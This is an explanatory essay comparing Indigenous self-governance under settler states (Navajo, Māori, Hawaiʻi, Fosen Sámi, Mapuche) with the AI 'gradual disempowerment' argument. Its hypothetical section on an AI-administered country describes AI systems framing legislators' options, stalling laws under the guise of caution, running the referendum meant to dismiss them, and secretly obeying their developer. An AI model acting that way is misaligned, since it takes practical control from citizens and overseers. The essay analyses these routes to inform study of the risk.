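# What decides whether a weaker party keeps real self-governance under a much stronger power: Indigenous sovereignty and gradual human disempowerment by AI

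## The question, the historical cases and the concern about AI

An Indigenous nation is a people that governed itself before colonisation and continues as a political community. Indigenous self-governance is that people's continuing power to make, carry out and change decisions about its own affairs. It survives, to very different degrees, inside settler states, which are countries whose founders came from elsewhere, stayed, took most of the land and became the majority or the ruling group. Some AI researchers have recently raised a related concern that humanity as a whole could slowly lose control of its societies to AI systems, or to whoever commands those systems. Indigenous history offers a long record of what happens to self-governance when another party becomes far stronger.

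Indigenous peoples have ended up with very different degrees of self-government in countries with similar histories. The Navajo Nation in the United States makes and enforces its own laws on a reservation of 16 million acres, about the area of Lithuania, while no Aboriginal nation in Australia has anything comparable. This is surprising because the two countries, along with Canada and New Zealand, have so much in common. In all four, settlers gained a crushing advantage in numbers and weapons. Cornell (2006), in *Indigenous Peoples, Poverty and Self-Determination*, lists many other similarities, including English common law and a past in which Indigenous peoples lost enormous resources and much of their social organisation. All four countries are also rich and rank near the top of the United Nations' development rankings, though their Indigenous minorities have much poorer health and social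 conditions, as Cooke, Mitrou and colleagues (2007) note in *Indigenous well-being in four countries*.

Indigenous self-governance varies widely. Imai (2008), in *Indigenous Self-Determination and the State*, describes nations that make law over a defined territory on inherent authority, which no settler statute gave them. Other communities run services or pass by-laws with powers the settler legislature has delegated. Some peoples share in managing land and resources, and some have guaranteed places in state institutions, as Māori do in New Zealand's Parliament. One country may have all of these at once. Imai finds the greatest autonomy in the United States and in the more recent Canadian agreements.

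### Treaties, reserved land and trusteeship

A treaty here was an agreement between a colonial or settler government and an Indigenous nation as a political body. The settler side usually wanted land or peace, and the Indigenous side usually wanted secure possession of its remaining land. European powers had practical reasons to make treaties. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the US agency that manages relations with tribes, cites the tribes' strength in numbers, their control of natural resources and the European habit of making treaties with foreign countries.

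A reservation is land that a treaty, statute or executive order sets aside as a tribe's permanent homeland. Canadians call it a reserve. The United States has about 326 reservations, which vary enormously in size. The smallest is a 1.32-acre plot in California that holds a tribal cemetery. Cornell writes that nearly all the reserved lands in Canada are tiny.

Trusteeship is the odd part of the American arrangement because it protects tribes but leaves legal title to most reservation land with the stronger party, the federal government. The government must manage that land for the tribe's benefit, a duty that courts can enforce. This trust responsibility also covers treaty rights and resources, and it generally keeps state governments from taxing or governing reservations.

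### Four countries

The United States made its first treaty with an Indigenous nation, the Delawares, in 1778, and the Senate ratified 370 such treaties before Congress ended the practice in 1871. In the 1830s the Supreme Court described tribes as "domestic dependent nations" that kept their own powers of government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) recounts how policy has swung back and forth since. From 1887 the government split many reservations into individual plots and offered the leftover land to settlers. In 1934 Congress encouraged tribes to organise governments again, but in the 1950s and 1960s it ended the recognition of about 109 of them. In 1975 it made tribal self-determination official policy. The country now has 575 federally recognised tribes, about 40 percent of them in Alaska. The Census Bureau estimated the American Indian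 and Alaska Native population at 4.5 million in 2007, or 1.5 percent of the total, including people of mixed descent. Fewer than half that number were enrolled members of a tribe.

Canada also has a long series of treaties, and saw much less open warfare. For most of Canada's history, the Indian Act of 1876 and its successors governed First Nations. Elected band councils could pass by-laws on local matters and do little else. The Inuit and Métis, the country's other Aboriginal peoples, had almost no formal recognition as groups. In 1969 Pierre Trudeau's government proposed to abolish Indian status and dismantle the reserves, but backed down because of First Nations' anger and court rulings on Aboriginal title. The constitution has recognised "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" since 1982. By 2008 governments had signed more than a dozen significant land agreements, ranging from 136,000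 square miles for the Inuit of the Eastern Arctic to 2.7 square miles for the Tsawwassen in British Columbia. Indigenous people made up a little over 4 percent of Canada's population in about 2000.

Britain began settling Australia in 1788 without treaties, and recognised neither Aboriginal sovereignty nor Aboriginal occupation of the land. A 1967 referendum gave the federal government power to make laws for Aboriginal people. As late as 1971, a court held that the continent had been *terra nullius*, legally empty, when the first settlers landed. The High Court did not recognise native title until 1992, in the Mabo case. Around 2000, Indigenous people made up just over 2 percent of the population and were much more likely than Māori or American Indians to live in remote regions.

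New Zealand has one founding treaty, which representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs first signed at Waitangi on 6 February 1840. About 540 chiefs were party to it, according to NZHistory, a government history site. The English text gave Queen Victoria sovereignty, according to the national encyclopedia Te Ara, while the Māori text gave her the weaker power of governance and guaranteed the chiefs *te tino rangatiratanga*, or chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasured things. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, put the Māori population at 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840, when there was about one settler for every 40 Māori. By 1860 the two groups were equal in size and 65 percent of the land had left Māori ownership. The government confiscated more during the wars of the 1860s. The Māori population fell to a low of about 42,000 in 1896. Legislation in 1975 formally recognised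 the treaty again and created a tribunal that hears Māori grievances. By June 2025 there were an estimated 932,300 Māori, 17.5 percent of the country's population, according to official figures in Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026).

Indigenous peoples' present share of the population does not explain how much self-government they have. If it did, Māori would have the most territorial self-government and American tribes the least, but the reverse is closer to the truth. Indigenous people make up nearly the same share of the population in Australia and the United States, yet the two countries are at opposite ends of the range of self-government. Population at the time of the original bargain might matter more, but Māori vastly outnumbered settlers in 1840, and Imai reports that New Zealand's later land settlements did not bring the combination of land and jurisdiction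 that American tribes have.

Treaties explain the outcomes somewhat better, since Australia had none, but they still leave much unexplained. Canada's treaty nations spent most of a century under councils with little more than by-law powers, and American tribes with treaties went through both the break-up of reservations and the terminations of the 1950s. *Processes of native nationhood* (Cornell) describes Indigenous peoples in all four countries reclaiming self-government over roughly three decades, with no comparable shift in population or military force. Something other than strength and treaties must explain part of the outcomes.

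### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most early accounts of catastrophe from AI involved a sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system outmanoeuvres the people in charge of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, describe a slower route. They call it gradual disempowerment: the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people step by step. No system has to plot against anyone. Their argument has six claims:

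1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate human control, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
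4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, for example, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift continues across all of them, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and the loss could be effectively irreversible. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

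The remaining claims depend on the second. Deliberate control includes citizens voting, customers choosing what to buy and legislatures passing laws. Reliance on participation works without anyone deliberately using it. A government that needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to serve and pay, whatever its constitution allows. A firm that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and people may not notice it while it still operates. It would fade as substitutes for human workers became cheap, without any vote or announcement.

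The argument therefore depends mostly on the third claim, which in turn depends on how far AI can replace people. *Position* concerns machines that do better than humans in almost every social role, a much stronger condition than machines that help humans do their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress throughout this literature. The argument does require that assumption, but the objection is weaker than it may sound, since AI has kept improving quickly. Continued progress would show only that AI could replace people, not that governments and firms would then stop serving them. The history of weaker parties has some bearing on that second question.

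Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people hold a shrinking share of power while their lives stay comfortable or even improve. Similarly, Europe's aristocrats lost much of their influence as a class when industry created new fortunes, but many of them lived as well as before. In the absolute case, people lose the means to protect their interests and, in the extreme, cannot secure food or shelter.

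Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of cultures that flourish in some respects but remain marginal in the wider society. By this analogy, human culture might continue in a world where AI produced and directed most of what mattered.

The example describes the present reasonably well but omits the worst period that came before it. Pool and Kukutai report that in any given region of New Zealand, land loss was followed by a marked rise in child deaths, which took decades to reverse. A Māori girl born in the 1880s could expect to live a little over 20 years, while a girl born to settlers could expect more than 55. Of Māori girls born in the 1890s, 40 percent died before their first birthday. Introduced diseases caused much of the harm, and nothing in the AI argument corresponds to them. Still, Māori suffered absolute losses before reaching a marginal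 but recovering position. Their relative disempowerment was not stable while someone else controlled the land they lived on.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to restore it, even if people could remain alive and prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to machines does not by itself amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Similarly, when an outside agency runs an Indigenous nation's schools or clinics, the nation's self-governance depends largely on whether it can take them back.

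### Who the stronger party would be

The settler state in this comparison could correspond to AI systems acting with little human direction, or to an AI-empowered actor, meaning a person, company or government whose power over others rests on control of advanced AI. Discussions of AI risk often conflate the two, though they call for different precautions. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish them and point out that harmful human use may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

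*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models in practice, predicts that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI agents. If those teams outperform unaided people while their output drifts away from human values, important work could diverge from what people want even though the teams still include humans.

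The historical comparison probably fits AI-empowered actors better than AI systems acting for themselves. Settler states were run by people and had voters, courts, rivals and a reputation abroad. A company or government that commands powerful AI would have at least some of these, but AI systems acting for themselves might have none, and might want nothing that people can supply. The comparison is imperfect even for AI-empowered actors, because every settler state needed human soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, while a government with sufficiently capable AI might need very few.

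## Self-government on paper and in practice

Comparing outcomes takes two measures, because a people can hold treaty powers that it never gets to use, or govern itself for years without any law that permits it. Formal autonomy is the decision-making power that a group holds under a law, treaty or constitution. Practical autonomy is the decision-making power that a group can use without the stronger party stopping its decisions, reversing them, or leaving them legally intact but withholding the money, staff or information they need.

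Self-government on paper and self-government in practice both vary by degree, by subject and over time. A tribe may have full control over who counts as a member and hardly any over its water. It is therefore more useful to ask about a particular power in a particular year than whether a nation is autonomous.

Autonomy is easy to confuse with other things that often accompany it. One is material welfare, but a people can live comfortably under somebody else's decisions or stay poor while governing itself. Another is cultural survival, but a government can protect a minority's language and customs while deciding everything else for it. Consultation lets a group be heard, but the stronger party still decides. Seats in the stronger party's legislature give a group some say over the whole country, but the majority can still outvote it on its own affairs. New Zealand's Parliament has had Māori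 seats since the 1860s, and it went on passing land laws that Māori opposed.

### Five questions

Five questions help to locate practical autonomy. Each kind of decision needs its own answers.

1. Who decides? This means whoever chooses among the options, and also whoever draws up the options if nobody else can add to them.
2. Who can override? An outsider may be able to veto a decision, cancel it afterwards or delay it indefinitely.
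3. Who pays? If the money comes from the stronger party, a budget cut can end a power that no law has touched.
4. Who enforces? Somebody has to carry out the decision when others resist, and those others may include the stronger party's own officials.
5. Who can change the arrangement? An override defeats a single decision, while a change to the arrangement alters who makes all the later ones.

Hardly any government could answer "we do" to all five questions. A city relies on national courts and often on national grants, yet few people would call it powerless. The danger is greatest when one outsider holds several of these powers and nobody can restrain it. Counting the good answers would not measure self-government, because a single bad answer can cancel the rest.

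### Hawaiʻi and the King Country

The Hawaiian Kingdom had about as much formal autonomy as a country can have. Kamehameha I established a single monarchy over the islands in 1810. In a joint declaration in 1843, reproduced in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28*, Britain and France promised to treat the islands as an independent state and "never to take possession". No other nation in Oceania had that status at the time, according to *The importance of these documents to our current conversation around sovereignty*, an article in the Hawaiian newspaper Ka Wai Ola. The United States also recognised the Kingdom and made five treaties or conventions with it between 1826 and 1887.

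The Hawaiian Kingdom fell within four days in January 1893. The U.S. Congress recounted the events a century later in an apology, *S.J. Res. 19* (1993). On 14 January the American minister in Honolulu, John L. Stevens, conspired with a small group of non-Hawaiian residents to overthrow the government. Two days later armed US naval forces landed and took up positions near the government buildings and the royal palace. On 17 January a committee representing sugar planters, missionaries' descendants and financiers deposed Queen Liliʻuokalani and proclaimed a provisional government, which Stevens recognised.

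The queen yielded under protest to the United States rather than to the new government, and her statement asked Washington to examine the facts and reinstate her. She was relying on the Kingdom's formal status, and this came close to working. A presidential investigator, James Blount, concluded that American representatives had abused their authority. The United States recalled Stevens, and President Grover Cleveland described the overthrow as an "act of war" and called for the monarchy's restoration. The provisional government refused to step down. An annexation treaty could not win the required two-thirds of the Senate, but Congress annexed the islands in 1898 by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. The transfer included 1.8 million acres of crown, government and public land, for which Native Hawaiians received no compensation.

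Judged by the five questions, the Kingdom's weakness was enforcement. Congress concluded that the insurrection would have failed without American help because the insurgents lacked popular support and arms. Members of the provisional government gave a Senate committee a different account in 1894 and defended Stevens's conduct. But Congress had little reason to exaggerate its own country's guilt.

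Māori in Te Rohe Pōtae, or the King Country, a district in New Zealand's North Island, had real power but no statute to support it. After Crown soldiers invaded neighbouring Waikato in 1863, the leaders of Te Rohe Pōtae responded by declaring an *aukati*, a boundary around a zone of Māori authority. Their people governed themselves behind it for two decades. The Waitangi Tribunal (2018), which hears Māori claims against the Crown, calls that length of time unprecedented.

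Several chiefs from the district had, however, signed the Treaty of Waitangi, and the Tribunal found that they had kept full chiefly authority. But the Crown had not put the treaty's guarantee into effect in the district, and in June 1883 the leaders petitioned Parliament to do so and to recognise their *mana whakahaere*, or self-determination over their territories. In effect, they were trying to gain formal recognition of their autonomy while they still had some in practice.

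The government wanted to run the North Island's main railway through the district, so it negotiated. According to the Tribunal, Crown representatives were at times dishonest in those talks, and the Crown later broke many of its agreements about the railway. In 1886 it brought in the Native Land Court, which turned communal land into individual titles against the express wishes of the people there. Communities had been able to refuse as a body, but government agents could now approach owners one by one. The government also passed laws to control sales and keep prices low. Between 1890 and 1905 more than 640,000 acres, a third of the district, left Māori ownership.

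The chiefs of Te Rohe Pōtae were in a strong position on who made decisions and who enforced them, but only Parliament could rewrite the law of land ownership, so the Crown did not have to invade. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Tribunal finds serious Treaty breaches in report on Te Rohe Pōtae claims* describes how the Crown continued to impose land legislation after 1900, although Māori in the district still expected to run their own lands and communities.

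### The Fosen wind farms

The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-west Russia. The three Nordic countries each have an elected Sámi parliament. Norway's Sámi parliament, which opened in 1989, advises the state and administers some language and cultural programmes, but it does not license power plants. When developers wanted to build wind farms on the Fosen peninsula in central Norway, a state directorate decided whether to license them, and the energy ministry decided appeals.

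Two Sámi herding groups, or *siidas*, graze up to 2,100 reindeer between them on Fosen's pastures. The directorate licensed the wind farms in 2010, and the ministry rejected the siidas' appeals in 2013. The developers then got possession of the land before the courts had settled the dispute. The 71-turbine Roan wind farm started up in 2019, and the 80-turbine Storheia wind farm was complete in 2020. Each was Norway's largest when it opened.

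In *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021), all eleven justices of the Supreme Court of Norway sided with the herders in a dispute over wind farms on Fosen. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture. The court held that a project breaches Article 27 if it has a substantive negative effect on that right, taking other past and planned projects into account. The wind farms met this test because the herders had in practice lost important late-winter pastures, which threatened the existence of reindeer herding there.

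The developer argued that the court should weigh this harm against the need for renewable energy. The justices replied that Article 27 does not allow this balancing, since a majority could then limit a minority's protection whenever it had a legitimate need. They accepted that balancing might be allowed if Article 27 conflicted with another basic right, but found no such conflict here because the authorities could have chosen less harmful sites.

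Consultation did not make the licences valid either. The authorities had consulted closely with the herders and changed some details at their request, which the court counted in the state's favour but did not treat as decisive. The court also rejected a lower court's remedy of paying to feed the reindeer in winter. Half the herd would have spent about 90 days each winter in a fairly small enclosure, which nobody had tried in Norway.

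The justices declared the licences invalid, but they did not order anyone to stop or remove the turbines. They formally ruled that the compensation proceedings for the two wind farms were inadmissible. Although the herders had won, the ruling therefore cancelled the roughly 44.6 million kroner that the lower court had awarded to each siida. It was still the first time Sámi parties had won a Supreme Court case against a development project on human rights grounds, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*.

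The turbines kept running after the judgment, and eighteen months later, in April 2023, the ministry started a mediation. The southern siida settled that December. Under the terms reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, it receives 7 million kroner a year for 25 years while the wind farm operates, and any renewal after that requires its consent. The northern siida continued to demand the demolition of more than 40 turbines but settled on 6 March 2024. Under the terms in the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024), it accepted wind power at Roan until the concession expires and gained a veto over any extension. The owner promised a substantial payment, and the state aimed to provide extra winter pasture by the winter of 2026/27. The ministry then closed its review of the licence. Aneo, the wind farm's owner, said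 in its *Agreement on an amicable settlement in Nord-Fosen* (2024) that power production would continue as before.

The right the herders had in 2021 protected them from a certain kind of harm but did not let them decide how people use the land. The settlements gave them some formal autonomy, but only over a single decision about 25 years away, and until then somebody else decides about the turbines.

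### Approval clauses in tribal constitutions

Many of the tribal governments organised under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 needed a federal official's signature on some of their laws. In *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under I. R. A* (1947), Theodore Haas, chief counsel of the federal Indian Service, counted 258 elections on whether to come under the Act. In these elections, 181 tribes accepted it and 77 refused. Ninety-three tribes and communities had adopted constitutions by the time he wrote.

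The Act gave these tribes some substantial powers, including the power to block any sale or lease of tribal land, which remains in the U.S. Code. But the Secretary of the Interior, the cabinet member responsible for Indian affairs, had to approve each constitution and every amendment. Many constitutions also required the Secretary's approval for particular kinds of tribal law, such as taxes on non-Indians.

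Congress had not asked for that last requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Kerr-McGee Corp. v. Navajo Tribe* (1985) that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which helped tribes write their constitutions, had a policy of including approval clauses. The Rosebud Sioux constitution of 1935 required approval for taxes on non-Indians, while the Saginaw Chippewa constitution of 1937 let the council tax without approval. Haas maintained that officials took scrupulous care to make each draft reflect the Indians' wishes. Both accounts could be true, since a drafting committee new to the work might easily accept a standard clause from the people helping it.

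The Navajo had rejected the Act in 1935, by 7,992 votes to 7,608. In 1978 their council imposed a 3 percent tax on the value of leases on tribal land and a 5 percent tax on business receipts. Kerr-McGee, a company with mineral leases on the reservation, sued, arguing that the taxes needed the Secretary's approval. It lost because no federal law required approval and the Navajo had never adopted a constitution that did. Having rejected the Act, the Navajo could therefore tax a mining company without federal approval, which many tribes that had accepted it could not do. The court also observed that the Navajo could gain independence "only by financing their own police force, schools, and social programs".

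An approval clause in a tribe's constitution could keep the tribe from adopting its own water laws for decades. In 1975 Interior Secretary Rogers Morton told officials to disapprove any tribal water law that needed the department's approval, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Takes Action to Restore Tribal Authority to Adopt Water Laws* (2022). In a letter to tribal leaders, the U.S. Department of the Interior (2022) described the order more mildly, as withdrawing junior managers' authority to approve such laws until the department took further action. The two versions probably differed little in practice, because the department issued no regulation in the nearly fifty years that followed. The order did not affect most tribes, because their constitutions had no such clause for water. It did affect the Ute Indian Tribe, even though the tribe had adjudicated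 water rights, according to a news release carried by ICT, an Indigenous news service. The department lifted the order in April 2022.

Officials could also weaken a council without vetoing anything. Haas describes superintendents who stayed away from council meetings, kept Indian leaders uninformed about reservation programmes and made plans without them. The Act gave councils the right to advise on federal spending for their tribes, but officials partly ignored it. Haas was defending the programme, which makes these admissions more believable.

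The approval power had limits. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Review of Tribal Legislation Is No Broader than Is Permitted*, a summary of administrative rulings, explains that where only a tribe's constitution requires review, the Secretary can review only what the constitution allows. If the constitution sets a deadline, the power lapses when the deadline passes. Tribes can also remove the approval requirement, and the department now encourages them to. Under the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Secretarial Election Procedures* (2015), however, a tribe must do this through one last Secretarial election, which the department conducts under federal voting rules.

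Some of the business charters that tribes received under the Act gave them a better way to end supervision. After a fixed number of years, a tribal council could ask the Secretary to end certain supervisory powers. If the Secretary refused, two-thirds of the tribe's eligible voters could end them anyway.

### What formal status is worth

The table places each case at a particular time, because most of them moved.

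| | Substantial practical autonomy | Little practical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal autonomy** | Navajo taxation after the 1985 ruling | The Hawaiian Kingdom during the overthrow of January 1893; water laws of tribes with approval clauses, 1975–2022 |
| **Little or no formal autonomy** | Te Rohe Pōtae behind the aukati, from 1863 to the mid-1880s | The Fosen siidas' say over the wind farms before the settlements |

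The tribal water laws are a borderline case because the tribes' formal power itself depended on approval. Fosen is also a borderline case, because the siidas' legal right in 2021 was strong but protected their culture without giving them any power to decide.

Formal status can help a weaker party even without force behind it, despite what happened in Hawaiʻi. At Fosen, the companies and the ministry needed the herders' agreement once the licences were found invalid, and the herders got land, money and a future veto in return. The Navajo Nation imposed no such tax on the mining companies until 1978, but its power to tax outsiders survived, and the Supreme Court later upheld it in full. In Te Rohe Pōtae, the 1840 treaty did little for the petitioners of 1883, but 135 years later the Tribunal relied on it to recommend that Parliament pass a law affirming the district's right to autonomy.

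Formal status is better understood as a claim that a group may be able to use later. To use it, the group has to survive as a body that can press the claim, and someone within the stronger party has to be willing to honour it. The group may also suffer losses in the meantime that later recognition cannot reverse. The Tribunal, for example, could recommend a law but could not undo a century of land loss. The 1993 apology to Native Hawaiians acknowledged that they had never directly given up their claim to sovereignty, but stated that it settled no claims against the United States.

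These examples probably make formal status look more protective than it is, because peoples that have dispersed or died out can't bring lawsuits. A formal procedure can also hurt the weaker party by making a loss look voluntary. For example, tribes voted for constitutions that contained approval clauses, so a later official could reasonably say they had agreed to them.

Formal status seems well worth having but unreliable on its own. It is most useful to a group that still has some practical power. The leaders of Te Rohe Pōtae were right to seek legal recognition in 1883, before the railway and the Land Court arrived. They failed because the Crown would not grant recognition on terms that bound the Crown.

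### A country that AI systems administer

In a hypothetical rich democracy some decades from now, citizens still elect a parliament. Every adult owns an equal share in a fund that holds the country's AI companies, and lives comfortably on the dividends. AI systems draft the laws, run the agencies, settle most disputes and direct the machines that do the policing. No statute has taken any power away from the voters, so their formal autonomy is complete.

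Suppose a parliament votes on every bill, but AI systems write the bills, the alternatives and the briefings on both. Members are still deciding if they can get a rival draft from an independent source. Otherwise, their position is much like that of a tribe in 1935 voting on a constitution that contained the Bureau of Indian Affairs' standard clause.

The Interior Department held up tribal water laws for decades without any new statute. An AI system that runs every agency could likewise delay a law it had reason to obstruct, even with no legal power to override it. There would always be a conflicting rule to resolve or an assessment to finish, and voters would find it hard to tell obstruction from caution.

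In one sense the citizens pay, because they own the companies. But AI systems keep the share register, and the state no longer needs anyone's labour or income tax. A generous dividend is evidence of the shareholders' welfare, but it does not show whether they could replace the management.

Enforcement is the weakest point, as it was in Honolulu. If the country's highest court ruled against the AI administration, only that administration could carry out the ruling. The Fosen herders won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, but the ministry that had upheld the licences still controlled what happened next.

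The constitution lets voters change the arrangement by dismissing the AI systems in a referendum. But the systems would run that referendum, much as the Interior Department runs Secretarial elections. Even after a fair vote to dismiss them, someone else would immediately have to collect taxes and keep the hospitals open. If no people or independent systems could do that, voters could hardly use this right, even if the AI systems did not object.

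These answers do not prove that the citizens have lost power. If the systems faithfully carry out every instruction, including an instruction to stand down, the citizens have delegated a great deal of work but kept their practical autonomy. Alternatively, the systems might quietly obey the company that built them, which would then hold the override. A country in either situation could have the same constitution, elections and dividends. Its citizens could find out which situation they were in only by testing it, for instance by reversing a decision that the systems had recommended or by handing one agency back to human staff for a year. Such tests would be safer early, while people could still take over if the systems failed.

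## What the stronger party needs and what coercion would cost it

The Crown did not invade Te Rohe Pōtae during its two decades of self-government, probably because the district was not worth another war. The district's leaders had leverage, which means anything a weaker party can give, withhold or make difficult so that the stronger party is better off letting it govern itself.

A simple inequality captures the idea. Self-government survives as long as:

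*value of cooperation + cost of coercion > value of what the stronger party could take*

A state that leaves its neighbour alone gets the benefits of cooperation, such as trade or help in war. A state that attacks gets the land, but it suffers losses in the fighting and gives up the cooperation. Peace is therefore the better choice if the cooperation and the avoided losses are together worth more than the land.

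Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation with an Indigenous nation is worth 40 to a settler state, the nation's land is worth 100, and coercion would cost the state 80. An attack would net only 20, so the state does better to trade. A generation later, trade has shrunk and the settlers have multiplied, so cooperation is worth 10 and coercion costs 30. The land is still worth 100, but an attack now nets 70, so the state does better to attack. The nation can therefore lose its land even if the settlers have not become greedier.

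A nation's leverage can also shrink without anyone noticing, so a long peace is poor evidence that the nation is safe. If the value of cooperation had fallen only to 25 while coercion still cost 80, the total would be 105, and the state would go on trading as before.

The inequality oversimplifies by treating the state as a single actor with one set of gains and losses, although the people who want a war often leave others to bear the losses. It also treats force as all or nothing, but a state can threaten, crowd and harass people without declaring war. Whatever the state would lose by breaking a promise is included in its losses from coercion.

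### Furs, allies and rival empires

The French around the Great Lakes depended on Native hunters and traders for furs and on Native warriors for help against Britain. *The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) describes the shared world that the French and the region's Algonquian peoples built from about 1650, with its own chiefs, ceremonies and gift exchanges. Much of it grew out of misunderstandings. Each side justified what it wanted by appealing to what it believed were the other's values, and a false parallel between their cultures worked as well as a true one if both sides accepted it.

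In a preface written twenty years later, White listed what a middle ground required. A state had to meet non-state societies, with a rough balance of power between them. Each side had to need or want something the other had, and neither could have enough force to compel the other to provide it. *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (Deloria, 2006) highlights White's shorter version, that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". Being unable to dictate corresponds to a high cost of coercion, and being unable to ignore corresponds to a high value of cooperation.

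These conditions were uncommon. French traders carried the same ceremonies west of the Missouri River, but no lasting equivalent developed there. White also cites the historian Henry Reynolds, who found no middle ground in Australia. Britain had no rival empire there and no major export trade that relied on Aboriginal suppliers. Deloria doubts that the concept of a middle ground applies widely, because colonisers and Indigenous peoples were seldom so evenly matched in power. That seems right, but it also makes the Great Lakes a useful case, because the arrangement there weakened as its conditions disappeared.

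France gave up its claims in the region in 1763. British commanders had already cut back the gifts that kept the alliances going, and British settlers were moving into the upper Ohio Valley. A coalition that included the Odawa leader Pontiac then captured most of the smaller British posts. Britain responded by resuming diplomacy, and a royal proclamation that October reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Native nations. These nations had lost much of their leverage when they lost the French, and they regained some of it by making it harder for Britain to coerce them.

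The proclamation also made the Crown the only lawful buyer of their land. This protected them from private swindlers, but it also meant nobody could legally outbid the Crown. The United States later kept the rule, with itself as the only lawful buyer.

In its early years the United States had little money and a tiny army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, wrote in 1792 that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". Britain kept seeking Native allies and fought beside them in the War of 1812. After the peace of 1815, Britain never again backed them in a war against the United States, and in 1830 Congress passed a law to move eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi.

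British withdrawal cannot explain all of this. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which made land more valuable and resistance harder. Local demand for land also mattered. Settlers in Georgia wanted Cherokee farmland and the gold discovered on it, and the army eventually marched the Cherokee west. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west.

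### The Mapuche

The Mapuche of what is now southern Chile stayed independent until the 1880s. In an uprising that began in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spanish officials accepted the river as a frontier. War and slave raids continued, but the two sides also traded livestock and textiles and negotiated at regular assemblies.

Their political organisation made them hard to conquer. They had no capital to capture and no single ruler to depose, so winning a battle did little to bring them under control. The Hawaiian Kingdom was far easier to overthrow because its government was centred on one queen and one palace.

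Chile inherited the frontier at independence and began occupying the territory in the 1860s. By then landowners wanted the land for wheat, and railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles had made conquest easier. Argentina attacked the Mapuche and their neighbours on the other side of the Andes in the same years, so crossing the mountains no longer offered safety. Chilean troops completed the occupation in 1883. The government then put the Mapuche on small reserves and opened most of the remaining land to settlers. Within a generation, the land had become more valuable, conquest had become easier and escape had become harder, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

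### Wanting land rather than labour

Patrick Wolfe, a historian of settler colonialism, argued in 2006 that settlers wanted Indigenous land much more than Indigenous labour. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) quotes his phrase that settler colonialism "destroys to replace". Wolfe contrasted enslaved African children, who added to their owners' wealth, with Native American children, who added to the number of people with a claim to land that settlers wanted.

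Wolfe's argument describes a tendency, since settlers did exploit Indigenous labour in some places, including the cattle stations of northern Australia. But it explains why the fur trade protected Native communities only temporarily. Traders needed these communities as suppliers, but farmers gained land when they were driven out.

The comparison with slavery also shows that being needed is not enough to secure self-government. Planters depended heavily on enslaved workers but gave them no self-government, because they could force them to work. The value of cooperation therefore includes only what the stronger party cannot get by force.

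### Who pays for the fighting

War destroys lives and property that a settlement would save, so settlers and Native nations usually had reason to bargain. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why they still fought more as the nineteenth century went on. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, tribes at first often gave way when settlers moved in, and when they pressed a claim, the two sides typically negotiated.

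Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarizes data showing that the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

Anderson and McChesney's explanation centres on the standing army, a permanent force of full-time soldiers. Before Washington kept a standing army, settlers who wanted Native land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards, they could lobby for troops whose wages other people paid. Officers and commanders also had their own interest in fighting, since officers won promotion through battles and commanders could use the wars to justify a large force.

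Anderson later estimated the size of the effect. He found that the Mexican War of the 1840s added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25, according to *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, Birzer's (2017) review of his book. If that is right, the total cost of coercion mattered less than the share that fell on the people demanding war. Jefferson had complained in 1792 that a few intruders would impose the cost on everyone else, and a permanent army made that routine.

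The estimates probably attribute too much to the army. Anderson also credits better communications, which let the government coordinate its attacks, and railways and settlement were spreading west at the same time. The army shrank from about 57,000 soldiers in 1867 to half that in 1876, in the middle of the Plains wars. Part-time soldiers were not reliably more peaceful either. Colorado volunteers carried out the Sand Creek massacre of 1864, one of the worst of the period.

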